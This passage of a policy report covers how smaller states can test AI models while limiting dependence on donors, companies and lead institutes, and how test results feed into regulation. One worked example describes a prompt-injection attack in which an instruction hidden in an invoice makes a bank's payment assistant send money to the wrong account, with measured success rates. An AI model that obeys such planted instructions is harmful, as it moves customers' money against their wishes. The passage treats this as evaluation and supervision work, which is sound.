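Sharing even harmless information carries a risk. Thurnherr warns that institutes may all adopt the same methods and so repeat the same mistakes. The pilot supports this concern, because the teams discovered Singapore's low mathematics score only by running the test separately and comparing results. Members should probably wait to share their code until each has tried the test, or at least have one team work without the shared code.

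A small state is more likely to get sensitive information from one trusted partner than from all ten members at once. Thurnherr allows for sharing between two partners in the most sensitive cases, and Araujo and colleagues note that institutes in the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan had already made many bilateral agreements. Some of these are meant to share information from companies, including access to models.

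The state could also ask for a warning instead of the full result. A useful warning might identify the model and version, describe the kind of harm the model could help with and how serious that seems, and suggest what a hospital or bank should do. It does not need to include the prompts or the model's answers. In return, the state could report failures that occur in its own language, with the requests that caused them, to the same named person. Before the first serious case, the two institutes should agree in writing who may read these messages and whether either institute may pass them on.

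## Limiting dependence on donors, companies and lead institutes

A testing team can come to depend on outside partners in four ways. It may need a donor's money, a company's models and computing credits, or another institute's tools and methods. It may also have to go along with the political aims of the government helping it. These dependencies often overlap. For example, American cyber aid to Ukraine often paid for software licences from large American companies, according to The Record's *Europe urged to seize ‘opportunity’ by replacing US funding*. Ukrainian agencies therefore stood to lose the software along with the money.

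### Money from donors

Donor governments can change their aid budgets each year, and a crisis elsewhere can lead them to cut funding for a project that is going well. Britain's Global Cyber Programme planned to spend £13.8 million in 2022–23, but the government cut this to £5.6 million after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the UK government's review, the managers had to redesign the programme while helping to set up several new regional ones. The planned budget for 2024–25 was £17.3 million. A partner state would struggle to plan salaries around funding that changes this much.

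The reviewers recommended that projects last at least two years, be cancelled only in an emergency, and have staggered end dates so that only part of the budget comes up for reallocation at once. The Foreign Office had already moved one project, a fellowship for women in cybersecurity in the Gulf, to more secure funding in its regular budget from 2023–24.

The American cuts of 2025 were larger and faster. On 24 January the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, paused the State Department's foreign aid for 90 days. On 10 March he announced the cancellation of 83 percent of contracts at USAID, the American development agency. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) puts the loss to cyber assistance at more than $175 million and more than a dozen programmes.

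One of these was a $95 million contract with IBM to train security staff and protect critical infrastructure in Albania, Moldova, Azerbaijan, Kosovo and other countries. USAID could also tell IBM to send a response team within 72 hours of an attack. Washington Technology's *IBM contract for overseas cyber assistance canned amid USAID shutdown* (2025) reported that the contract ended in February 2025, with 46 of the programme's 60 months left. The GFCE's project database, Cybil Portal, still lists it as ongoing until December 2028 under *Cybersecurity Protection and Response Program (CPR)*.

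In Ukraine, dozens of people who had given technical help at hundreds of sites had their contracts cancelled or paused, and some equipment never arrived, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine becomes 'easy target' for Russian hackers*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The largest USAID contract for Ukrainian cybersecurity, worth $128 million, went to the consultancy DAI. The Ukrainian news site dev.ua quotes a complaint that many projects stopped halfway. DAI's *Ukraine—US Cybersecurity Activity in Ukraine* now gives the project's dates as 2020 to 2029, so the work may have resumed. A pause can still do lasting damage if trained people take other jobs before funding resumes.

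The cuts also affected AI assistance. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, reported that the aid freeze had shut down much of a new $50 million State Department fund for cyber and digital assistance. Planned projects included helping other countries develop safe and secure AI, so one of the main donors had barely started offering this kind of support when it stopped.

These accounts are good evidence of what the United States cancelled, but weak evidence of the harm the cancellations caused. Most of the warnings about harm come from former American officials, researchers who favour cyber aid, and people who lost contracts. Nobody seems to have measured whether attackers did more damage in Albania or Moldova afterwards.

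A state can protect itself a little by having several donors. The Tallinn Mechanism, through which a group of governments coordinates civilian cyber aid to Ukraine, lost roughly half of its funding when the United States froze its contribution. It survived, and its members announced a further €60.9 million in October 2025. The Government of the Netherlands (2025) put the total at €241.7 million. That figure is hard to reconcile with a loss of half of some €200 million earlier in the year, so it may include American pledges or money that the United States later restored.

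But donors often cut aid at the same time. Total aid fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, and 26 of the 32 donors in the main group of rich countries reduced theirs, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026), a German political foundation. American aid fell by 57 percent, German aid by 17 percent, and French and British aid by 11 percent each. A state that relied on these four donors to spread its risk would have faced cuts from all of them.

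Suppose a team has four donors, and each has a 15 percent chance of leaving in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three leave in the same year is 1.2 percent. Now suppose one year in ten is a crisis year, and each donor's chance of leaving is 60 percent in a crisis year and 10 percent in other years. The average is still 15 percent, but the chance of losing at least three in one year rises to 5.1 percent. Having four donors is still much better than having one, but a team that ignores shared crises would underestimate the risk of losing most of its donors at once by a factor of about four.

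Having several sources of support helps only if one can replace another. IrokoBench, a set of language tests led by African researchers, relied on five short-term sources, including computing credits, free model access and a dataset grant. If a project needs all five and each has an independent 80 percent chance of renewal, the project has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of continuing unchanged.

The partner state is better protected if it pays for a core team from its own budget. Suppose ten evaluators cost $30,000 each per year and the team runs eight tests at $12,200 each, the cost of the question-and-answer test described earlier. The annual total is about $398,000. If a donor pays three-quarters and leaves, the remaining $99,000 covers three salaries and not quite one test. The government could instead commit to funding four people and three tests, for about $157,000, and use the donor's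 money for everything above that. Some governments will find this share, 39 percent of the total, too high and should probably start with a smaller team.

### Models and credits from companies

A company can stop supplying a model for many reasons unrelated to the evaluator, such as a new product or an order from its government. The testing team can still publish last year's results, but it cannot repeat the test, and after a few months the results describe a model that fewer people use.

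Access through credits is also time-limited. Adan and colleagues checked the published terms of the programmes that African evaluation projects had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, so researchers had to apply again each time. None of the commercial programmes made public its rules on what researchers could publish.

The need to renew free credits, like the hope of future access, may make evaluators lenient. It may also steer them away from questions that could embarrass the company. OpenAI was closely involved in Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. It supplied free credits and some of the models tested, and it employed several of the co-authors. Nothing suggests that this changed the findings, but an outsider cannot easily rule it out.

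A state can avoid most of this dependence by paying for model access when it runs question-and-answer tests, since access is a small part of their cost. Free credits would give critics an easy reason to doubt the results. They make more sense for long agent tasks, which use the models far more heavily, or for training staff, where nobody will rely on the scores.

AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, relied on credits from Google and OpenAI, but it also has a smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, that others can run more cheaply. A testing team could likewise keep a version of each of its tests small enough to run from its own budget. It should also include at least one open-weight model every time it tests, so that part of its series of results continues whatever the companies do.

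### Tools and methods from other institutes

Dependence on another institute's software is usually mild. Inspect and Moonshot are both free, and a team that has a copy can keep using it, though somebody will eventually have to fix faults and add support for new models. The judgement behind a test is harder to replace. If a lead institute has always decided what counts as a harmful answer, the partner's staff may be able to run the software but not explain why an answer failed or adapt the rubric to suit their country.

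Adan and colleagues analyse this problem in terms of power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what a team tests, how it tests it and how it scores the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the test depends on.

Access concerns the terms on which a team gets the resources it needs, such as who qualifies, for how long, and whether the provider can withdraw them. Adequacy means that the test is rigorous and suits the place whose risks it is meant to measure. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue their work without anyone's approval.

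Authority over evaluation design can also be partial. Kenyan staff controlled the content of the fraud tasks they wrote for the Network's agent exercise, but Singapore's institute controlled the marking rules.

Combining the two kinds of authority gives four possible positions, to which Adan and colleagues attach these names:

| | Controls the infrastructure | Does not control the infrastructure |
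|---|---|---|
| Controls the design | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| Does not control the design | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

A team in the top right needs money or computers on secure terms. More computers would do little for a team in the bottom left, which would instead need a say in designing the next test. The EU's AI Office was in this position in the agent exercise, where it ran hacking tests that others had designed.

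### What the African projects show

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025, using public documents. In the table, "African" means that African institutions held the authority.

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird: speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African | African | High |
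| SAfriSenti: opinions in tweets in five Southern African languages | African | African | High |
| Lelapa: a small African language model | African | Partial | Partial |
| Uhura: science and truthfulness in six languages | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench: 15 kinds of task in 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench: three tasks in 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
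| Kenya in the Network's agent exercise | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Kenya in the Network's multilingual exercise | External | External | None |
| Qhala: critique of a medical benchmark | African | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | African | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Barcelona: AI reading of fetal ultrasound scans | External | External | Not assessed |
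| Georgia Tech: medical language models | External | External | Not assessed |

Only Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, and SAfriSenti, from two South African universities, reached high independence, and only they held both kinds of authority. Neither needed much equipment. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for Sunbird's roughly 20 hours on high-end chips, which would cost about $60 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. The SAfriSenti team used university computers and some paid cloud services, had no specific funding, and relied on volunteers to label more than 115,000 tweets.

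In the Barcelona study, researchers used a single consumer graphics card to train a model to interpret ultrasound scans, then tested it on 120 patients from hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria. The paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images but records no African role in the design or analysis. A lack of hardware therefore did not keep the African hospitals out of that work. Adan and colleagues blame a combined lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority. This is plausible, but the documents don't show whether the hospitals had asked for a larger role.

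Adan and colleagues argue that independence depends on authority over infrastructure. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They say the cases still add something, because control over design alone never raised independence above "partial".

However, this also seems to follow from their scoring rules. They rate a team as partially independent if it controls its design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A high rating also requires control over running the tests. A team with design authority but no infrastructure of its own could not have scored high whatever happened to it, so the twelve cases illustrate the argument well but could not have disproved it.

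The ratings also depend on how one counts a grant. Adan and colleagues count a foundation's money as the evaluator's own for the funded period, because the foundation can't take it back at will, whereas a company can withdraw its credits. On this basis, Sunbird controls its own infrastructure. The distinction is reasonable for a foundation like Hewlett but much less so for a government donor, as IBM's partners in Albania and Moldova found in 2025. If Hewlett's grant counted as external, SAfriSenti would be the only project left with both kinds of authority.

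A fairer test would measure independence by what teams did, such as whether they reran their tests on newer models after their first credits expired, or published a result that their provider disliked. If teams that controlled their own infrastructure did these things more often, that would be evidence of a real link between controlling infrastructure and independence. As far as the public documents show, none of the five benchmarking projects had secured computing power beyond its current project, which suggests that few would have managed many reruns.

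States that want to test frontier AI are also limited by companies' control over access to their models. Sunbird and SAfriSenti worked with models they could run themselves, but Uhura tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could not have reached a high rating. Almost every government faces the same limit, as Britain's brief loss of access to new American models showed.

### When relying on others is sensible

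Specialising is often a good decision. If every member of the Network ran every test, ten teams would repeat the same work and have less time for anything new. Adan and colleagues accept that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have agreed to let others run the models.

Reliance on a partner becomes harmful when the state would not notice a bad result, when it could not replace the partner before it had to make a decision, or when the partner has an interest in the result. A welfare ministry has this last problem if it lets the supplier of its scoring system test that system, even if the supplier has excellent engineers. Relying on foreign tests for biological weapons risks is reasonable if the state checks them as described earlier and can wait a few months if an institute stops publishing.

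A sensible division of work can also become harmful over time. Staff who only translate and mark answers get better at just those tasks, and each year it becomes more efficient for the lead institute to do the rest. After five years, the partner state may have no one who has ever run a test. This is a prediction that the three published exercises could not confirm, but it is a good reason to rotate the work before the need arises.

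Adan and colleagues propose helpful conditions for joint exercises. Each participant should lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models. The organisers should agree to written terms that last several years, and check automated marking in every language. Participants should be able to publish separately and keep using the tasks and tools they helped to build. Judging by the public record, Kenya's role in the agent exercise met none of these conditions in full. For example, the record shows no right to rerun the test.

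These conditions have drawbacks. If every member leads part of an exercise, someone has to keep the scoring rules consistent across the parts, and a team of ten may have nobody to spare for leading one. A new member could start with the right to keep and rerun the tasks in its own language, which the lead institute could grant in almost no time. Once its staff had done a few reruns, it could ask to lead a small part.

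### The political aims behind assistance

Donors are often fairly open about wanting influence. The UK government's review of its Indo-Pacific cyber programme lists three main outcomes, one of which includes more effective British influence and the adoption of British positions in the region. An intermediate aim is for partner countries to share British values, standards and principles. Most of the review's recommendations concern the influence outcome, so the programme seems to have been better at improving security than at winning agreement.

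American officials had similar aims. Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told The Cipher Brief that "we're not doing this as charity". Other experts interviewed by the publication expected cyber aid to win votes for American resolutions at the United Nations and make countries more open to American investors. *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*, a Just Security article by a former president of the GFCE, says the United States paid for the forum's work in the Western Balkans partly to counter Russia, and in the Pacific and Southeast Asia to limit Chinese interference.

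The best direct study of donors' motives is a master's thesis, *Drivers for International Cyber Capacity Building Investments* (van Tienhoven, 2021). Van Tienhoven interviewed representatives of Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, and compared UN votes with records of cyber projects, to learn whether donors gave cyber aid to win countries over in the dispute about who should govern the internet. One side in that dispute wants companies and civil society to share control, and the other wants more power for states. Van Tienhoven found that donors could use the aid to promote national interests, but that influencing this debate was never their only motive or even a priority.

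This usefully corrects the idea that cyber aid is mainly a way of buying votes. But donors' representatives have reason to describe their motives generously, and the thesis covers only one side of one dispute. A donor can want influence, safer networks and customers for its companies from the same project.

A donor government with political aims may fund tests of a rival country's models but show little interest in testing its own country's, or offer training only on software that its companies sell. The testing team may also hold back without being asked, because its director knows that the donor pays the salaries. Barmpaliou and Pawlak advise partner states to find out which part of a donor government supplies the money, since this usually shapes the aims of the funding and the choice of countries. A foreign ministry, a development agency and a cybersecurity authority in the same government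 may have quite different aims.

Being a loyal ally does not guarantee continued donor funding. Albania, a NATO member that suffered a serious Iranian cyberattack in 2022, lost its share of the IBM contract. The United States did exempt Costa Rica from the 2025 aid freeze. *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes Costa Rica as Washington's most vocal supporter in the region on security issues involving China, but also attributes the exemption to lobbying by the country's leaders and to the money coming from a newer State Department fund.

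A donor's priorities can also shift away from a whole organisation. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which it had helped to found, along with 65 other international bodies. It gave no separate reason for leaving the forum.

### American, Chinese and European offers

The current American offer is mainly commercial. The Commerce Department, which has begun to call AI "SI", for superintelligence, is setting up a national centre as the main gateway for exporting the technology (International Trade Administration, *National SI Center*, 2026). The department's export programme had received 78 applications by July 2026, and an official called the contest with China a race America has to win (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November the department selected the first 33 packages, each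 put together by several companies (Sina, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026). That month it also agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that Washington should run the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If it did, partner states might get better terms, but probably with more conditions.

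China combines infrastructure projects under its Digital Silk Road with open-weight models and a set of governance principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, present this as an alternative form of cooperation, but they also say China's framework, like the American and European ones, puts pressure on developing countries. China has sometimes stepped in where the United States withdrew. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, it replaced $4.4 million of American funding for clearing landmines in Cambodia. American analysts warn that China's technology companies create security risks for the countries that buy from them, and they may be right, though many of them also want those countries to buy American technology.

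The EU influences other countries largely through law. Companies that want to sell in the EU must follow its AI Act, and other governments may copy the Act because their exporters already comply with it. The EU also has a development programme for digital technology, with branches in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and has paid for cybersecurity training centres.

| | What a partner state can gain | How it may become dependent |
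|---|---|---|
| United States | Advanced chips and the strongest closed models | Washington can restrict exports, and companies can withdraw models |
| China | Models it can download and keep, and infrastructure | Suppliers may control repairs, upgrades and hosted versions of the models |
| European Union | A detailed legal model and help with institutions | Its rules may follow European priorities and need more staff than it has |

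None of these offers seems mainly about helping a state test models. A government could reasonably take something from all three, such as American chips, Chinese open-weight models and parts of the European law. It would then need to run the same tests on every supplier's models. If a fraud test covers a Chinese model, the team should also run it on the American and European models that people in the country use, whoever paid for the work. It helps to publish the list of models to be tested before accepting the money.

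Cai and Guan also recommend clauses against lock-in in agreements with foreign partners. Such a clause could let a testing team keep its data and transcripts in a format that other software can read, use equipment with any company's models, and receive several months' notice before support ends. It would not stop a determined government from withdrawing, but the team may still have working tools afterwards.

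States can also share some resources with one another. According to Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, has called for a "networked approach" to capacity building, with common datasets and shared standards for monitoring results. States could easily start with test questions and hand-marked answers in Kiswahili, which cost nothing to copy and which no single donor could take away.

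### Checking what would remain

A government can check its dependence on each partner by asking what it could still test a year after that partner left. A year is long enough for credits to expire, some trained staff to leave and old results to go out of date.

A hypothetical team of ten runs eight tests a year. A donor pays six of the salaries, and a foreign lead institute scores the team's agent tests. One American company gives the team free credits, and another rents it computing power. The last row of the table covers a dispute with the US government, in which the state might lose both companies' services at once.

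| Who leaves | What the team loses | What it could still test a year later | What would help now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor | Six salaries and most of the money for native speakers | Perhaps three local subjects a year | Pay for a core team from the national budget, and include somebody who can run the computers |
| The model company | New results on its closed models | Open-weight models and other companies' services | Pay for small tests, and keep every request and human mark |
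| The lead institute | Scoring of agent tests, and early warnings | Chat tests that the team already marks itself | Get the marking guide, and rerun the tasks in one language at home |
| The US government | Closed American models and rented chips, all at once | Open-weight models already on its own computers, and the state's welfare system | Keep local copies and at least one suitable computer |

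A real team should base its entries on a trial, because people tend to overestimate what they could do alone. Once or twice a year, the team could rerun 200 requests from an old test without the partner's accounts, software support or staff. It would use the same copy of an open-weight model as before, so a large change in the score would probably mean that somebody had lost a setting, a marking rule or a piece of knowledge. The trial should take about a week, and the staff should record each time they wanted to call the partner.

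Some gaps will be acceptable. If Britain stopped sending warnings about biological weapons, a small state might have no affordable replacement and could decide to go without. But if a ministry relies on a test to buy or approve systems, at least two of the government's own employees should be able to run it from start to finish, with a model and computers that no single partner can take away.

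## Using test results in regulation

A government that can run its own tests also needs somebody with the power to act on the results. In 2022 a court in Buenos Aires used that power to rule the city's facial recognition system unconstitutional. Two civil-society groups had challenged the system, which officials could legally use only to look for listed fugitives. Court-ordered examinations showed that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list.

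Galdon Clavell and Magaard contrast this with cases where nobody had to act. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches people's records across databases, but could not get access. Eticas audited a national job-matching algorithm in Latin America in 2020 and 2021, and the report never came out. Both auditors were competent, but no law obliged anyone to open the system or respond to the findings.

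### The levers

Nearly all states can decide which models their ministries, banks and hospitals may use, but few can force a frontier lab to change a model. The last column of the table is a guess based on companies' incentives.

| Lever | Evidence it needs | Who decides | How a foreign developer might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | A test of the exact product on the ministry's own task | The ministry that is buying | Offer a general certificate, or not bid |
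| Rules for banks, hospitals and telecoms | Error rates of the service in use, by language and group | The sector's regulator | Leave the work to its local customer |
| Consumer and data-protection law | Proof of false claims or unlawful use of personal data | The data-protection or consumer authority, then the courts | Change the app for that country, or appeal |
| Incident reporting | Logs of what the system did, and to whom | The sector's regulator or the national CSIRT | Report late, or blame the customer |
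| Conditions on market access | A standard test that any supplier can take | The legislature, then a ministry | Launch late, or not at all |
| Regional action | Results that several states accept | Ministers of the member states | Negotiate with the largest members separately |

Procurement is probably the easiest place to start, because a ministry doesn't need a new law to refuse to buy a product. Its contracts can also require suppliers, including foreign ones, to allow testing, give access to logs and report model changes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, South Korea's AI law only encourages companies to assess how "high-impact" systems affect people's rights, but it directs government agencies to give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

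Eticas assessed 13 AI systems from developers in Africa and the Asia-Pacific for the German development agency. The developers cooperated willingly, but fixing the problems earned them no certificate and no advantage in winning contracts. Either would have helped them. A ministry that offers such rewards needs to specify the evidence it wants, because a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, covers a company's procedures and not how its products behave.

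Regulators of banks and hospitals can examine the service as people use it. Eticas audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be getting worse. Each hospital's medical team negotiated the alert threshold, so a test by the developer alone could not show how well the system worked on a ward. At one hospital, the audit found that 68 percent of alerts about men aged 18 to 39 were correct, compared with 39 percent of alerts about women of the same age. The system also missed young women at risk disproportionately often.

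Data-protection authorities can sometimes act fastest. In February 2025 South Korea's authority announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese app DeepSeek over possible breaches of privacy law, without needing to show that the model was dangerous. But privacy law covers only certain harms, and a model that helps fraudsters may still handle personal data legally.

Incident reports help a testing team choose what to test next, and they give a regulator evidence of harm that no laboratory test can supply. They are useful only if companies keep adequate records. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at South Korea's parliament, argues that when an AI agent takes many quick steps, investigators need logs that let them reconstruct each one (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

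A developer that earns little in a country can leave rather than meet conditions on market access. These conditions also work poorly on open-weight models, since people can keep using copies after the developer has gone. For those models, a regulator usually has to deal with the local company that runs the service.

Countries that negotiate as a region have a larger market to bargain with, but most regional agreements so far are voluntary. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, lists the African Union's strategy, a guide from ASEAN and three Latin American declarations. These mainly set out principles and plans. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) suggests adding AI provisions to existing trade agreements. Those provisions could bind governments, but adding them would take years. Ministries in neighbouring countries could agree much sooner to put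 the same testing clause in their contracts.

### What the law allows in late 2026

| | Status | Can an authority demand information? | Can it demand tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026, with most investigations and fines deferred | Yes, when it suspects certain breaches | Developers of the largest models must assess risks and submit the findings |
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026, with time for existing systems to comply | The law bans concealing information that companies must disclose | High-risk systems need a conformity assessment |
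| European Union | Enforcement for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Yes | Yes, the AI Office can evaluate models |
| Kenya | Still a bill in June 2026 | Not under the bill until it passes | The bill would let a commissioner audit systems |

South Korea's science ministry can inspect a company's premises and compel it to hand over data. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to stop. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000). For high-impact systems, a company pays only if it ignores a corrective order, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026).

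The ministry has hardly begun to use these powers. It is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Companies objected to the investigation power before the law took effect, and Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported in 2025 that the government might soften it.

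The law's duties for the largest models also start too high to cover the small open-weight models that had some of the weakest safeguards in African languages. The threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European one, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Training operations are commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 31 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴, a thirty-sixth of the law's threshold.

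IAPP also reports that a company using someone else's AI does not have to take separate measures if the developer has met its obligations. In a case like Robot Laura's, that could leave nobody responsible for checking how a hospital's own settings affect its patients. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer quoted by 김, warned in November that a lender that builds its own model could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants about the model.

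Foreign companies do not want the same changes as these critics. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, objected to the draft rules on transparency and impact assessments. Amazon's cloud business has praised South Korea for putting guidance before punishment in the first year, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026).

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes that each ministry set measurable outcomes for AI in its field, and that the national standards institute design tests of whether systems achieve them. These tests would replace much of the required paperwork. This division of work is sensible because a health ministry should decide how many missed cases are too many, while specialists work out how to count them.

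South Korea is a poor example for most states without a frontier lab. Naver, LG and other Korean companies build their own large models, so the ministry that regulates AI has local developers to question and engineers to hire. The ministry also promotes the industry it regulates, which gives it a reason to keep developers' obligations light. Foreign developers also have more to lose by leaving South Korea than by leaving a poorer market.

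South Korea's thresholds are also hard to apply in smaller countries. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has a million daily users there or if its revenue is high enough. A million people is about 2 percent of South Korea's population, but 2 percent of a country of five million is only about 100,000.

Vietnam's position is closer to that of many partner states. Its law resembles the EU's but puts more stress on digital sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework*. The law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. Digital Policy Alert's *National Assembly adopted Law on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the law covers foreign entities operating in the country and requires conformity assessment, a check against set requirements, for high-risk systems.

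Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025) gives systems already in use 12 to 18 months to comply, according to a summary published with it, so some deadlines fall as late as September 2027. Conformity assessment gives a regulator evidence, but a state that copies Vietnam's approach should also give its own testers an explicit right to rerun the checks. The law firm Viet An Law lists a ban on exploiting tests or research to break the law, so a testing team that sends harmful requests would be wise to get written authority first.

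EU members without frontier labs can rely on the AI Office to supervise general-purpose models. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that the office's powers to enforce the rules and impose penalties began in August. Members still have to supervise many uses of AI within their own borders.

Elsewhere, the rules are often only proposals. Nigeria's House of Representatives gave four combined AI bills a second reading in December 2024. Okolo and Raji found that one of them provided for risk assessment but did not divide systems into risk levels or include technical specifications. A regulator would struggle to fail a system under such a law because it would not specify what counts as failing.

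### From a foreign test to a decision

Suppose a bank in East Africa wants its phone assistant to make payments. A criminal could hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the assistant send money to the wrong account. The bank gives the central bank a foreign institute's report, in which such attacks succeeded in 18 of 600 attempts in English, or 3 percent.

The central bank's staff first compare the test with the service:

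| | What the institute tested | What the bank will use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | March release | August release |
| Language | English | English and Kiswahili |
| Safeguards | Developer's filter switched on | A host that does not include the filter |
| Use | Reading email and booking meetings | Moving customers' money |

Nothing matches completely, so the 3 percent figure cannot justify approval. A UN report summarised in MLex's *UN call for united AI assessment and regulatory framework* (2026) similarly states that "capability does not equal appropriateness" and warns that older assessments are losing relevance. The foreign work is still useful because the staff can ask for the institute's tasks and adapt them to payments.

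They rerun 100 tasks in English on the bank's own system, and four attacks succeed. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 2 to 10 percent, which is compatible with the foreign result and makes a very large deterioration unlikely. They then run 200 tasks in Kiswahili, which native speakers have checked, and 22 attacks succeed. That is 11 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 16 percent.

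Before the test, the central bank decided that an assistant could move money unaided only if the upper end of the interval was below 5 percent. The Kiswahili service clearly fails. The English result is inconclusive because 100 tasks were enough to check the foreign report but too few to meet the central bank's rule.

The decision also depends on how often criminals will try the attack. If the bank handles two million payments a month and criminals target one in 10,000, they will make 200 attempts. At a success rate of 11 percent, 22 would succeed, and at $60 each the bank would lose $1,320 a month. If criminals learn that the attack works and target one payment in 100, the monthly loss rises to $132,000.

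The head of banking supervision therefore lets the assistant answer questions about balances, but requires customers to confirm each payment on a separate screen that the assistant cannot control. The bank has to report successful attacks within a day and tell the regulator before it changes the model. The staff give the supplier half of the failed tasks to help it fix the fault and keep the rest for a retest, because the supplier might otherwise fix only the examples it has seen.

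The bank may appeal, so the staff keep a record of the model version, settings, transcripts and human graders' marks, and give the bank time to reply before the order takes effect. They should also be able to explain why they did not simply accept the institute's result.

When a foreign report claims almost no failures, a short rerun can reveal a much higher failure rate. If the true rate is 5 percent, a team running 60 independent tasks has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of seeing at least one failure. It would need about 300 tasks for the same chance if the rate were 1 percent.

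### What supervisors need besides technical skill

The central bank's staff needed statistics and a little programming, but those skills were not enough to decide where to set the 5 percent limit. UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), written as part of a project with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, lists interpretation, dialogue and anticipation alongside technical competence.

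In the bank's case, interpretation means judging whether an 11 percent failure rate breaches a legal duty to keep payments secure. Dialogue means getting honest answers from the bank, the supplier and the fraud police, who may disagree about the cause. Anticipation means expecting criminals to change their behaviour once an attack works.

In the same volume, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposes a framework for building these abilities. An advanced authority would monitor systems in real time, but a new one would start by naming people responsible for AI oversight and keeping a library of past cases. Both first steps are cheap and sensible. A supervisor reviewing the next payment assistant could use the library to see what the central bank decided last time and why. The framework has seven parts and is still a proposal.

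The Dutch–UNESCO project also trained more than 700 civil servants from over 15 EU countries between December 2023 and December 2025. They worked through cases such as an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits. According to the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*, 97 percent of those who gave feedback thought the training met their needs. The published results do not measure whether the trainees supervised AI better afterwards.

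Many of the officials trained in the project may not have had the chance to use what they learned. The Dutch government published its draft bill naming ten AI supervisors only in April 2026 (de Wijs, 2026, *Legislative proposal*), four months after the project ended. Training officials before the law is ready can help them write a better one, but some will have changed jobs or forgotten the material by the time they can use it.

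### Whether demand or skills should come first

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that funded demand for AI evaluations should come before capacity, because people will learn to do evaluations once somebody has to pay for them. Regulators in poorer states may take years to require this, but development banks, aid agencies and foundations could do so in their next grant agreements.

They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year specifically on AI for development, and know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They want funders to:

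- require independent evaluation in proportion to a system's power over people, and include the cost in the project's budget
- examine what happens to those people, with help from local communities and experts
- add AI risks to the checks and impact evaluations that funders already carry out
- secure the right to publish before anyone knows the results
- pay for open tools that work with any company's models

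The cost looks manageable. If funders reserved 3 percent of that money, they would have $10.5 million to $18 million a year. That would pay for roughly 26 to 45 of the hypothetical ten-person teams described earlier, at about $398,000 a year each, including tests.

The best precedent comes from medicine. In 2005 medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register trials before publishing them, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57 percent before registration became mandatory to 8 percent afterwards, which suggests selective reporting had hidden many disappointing results.

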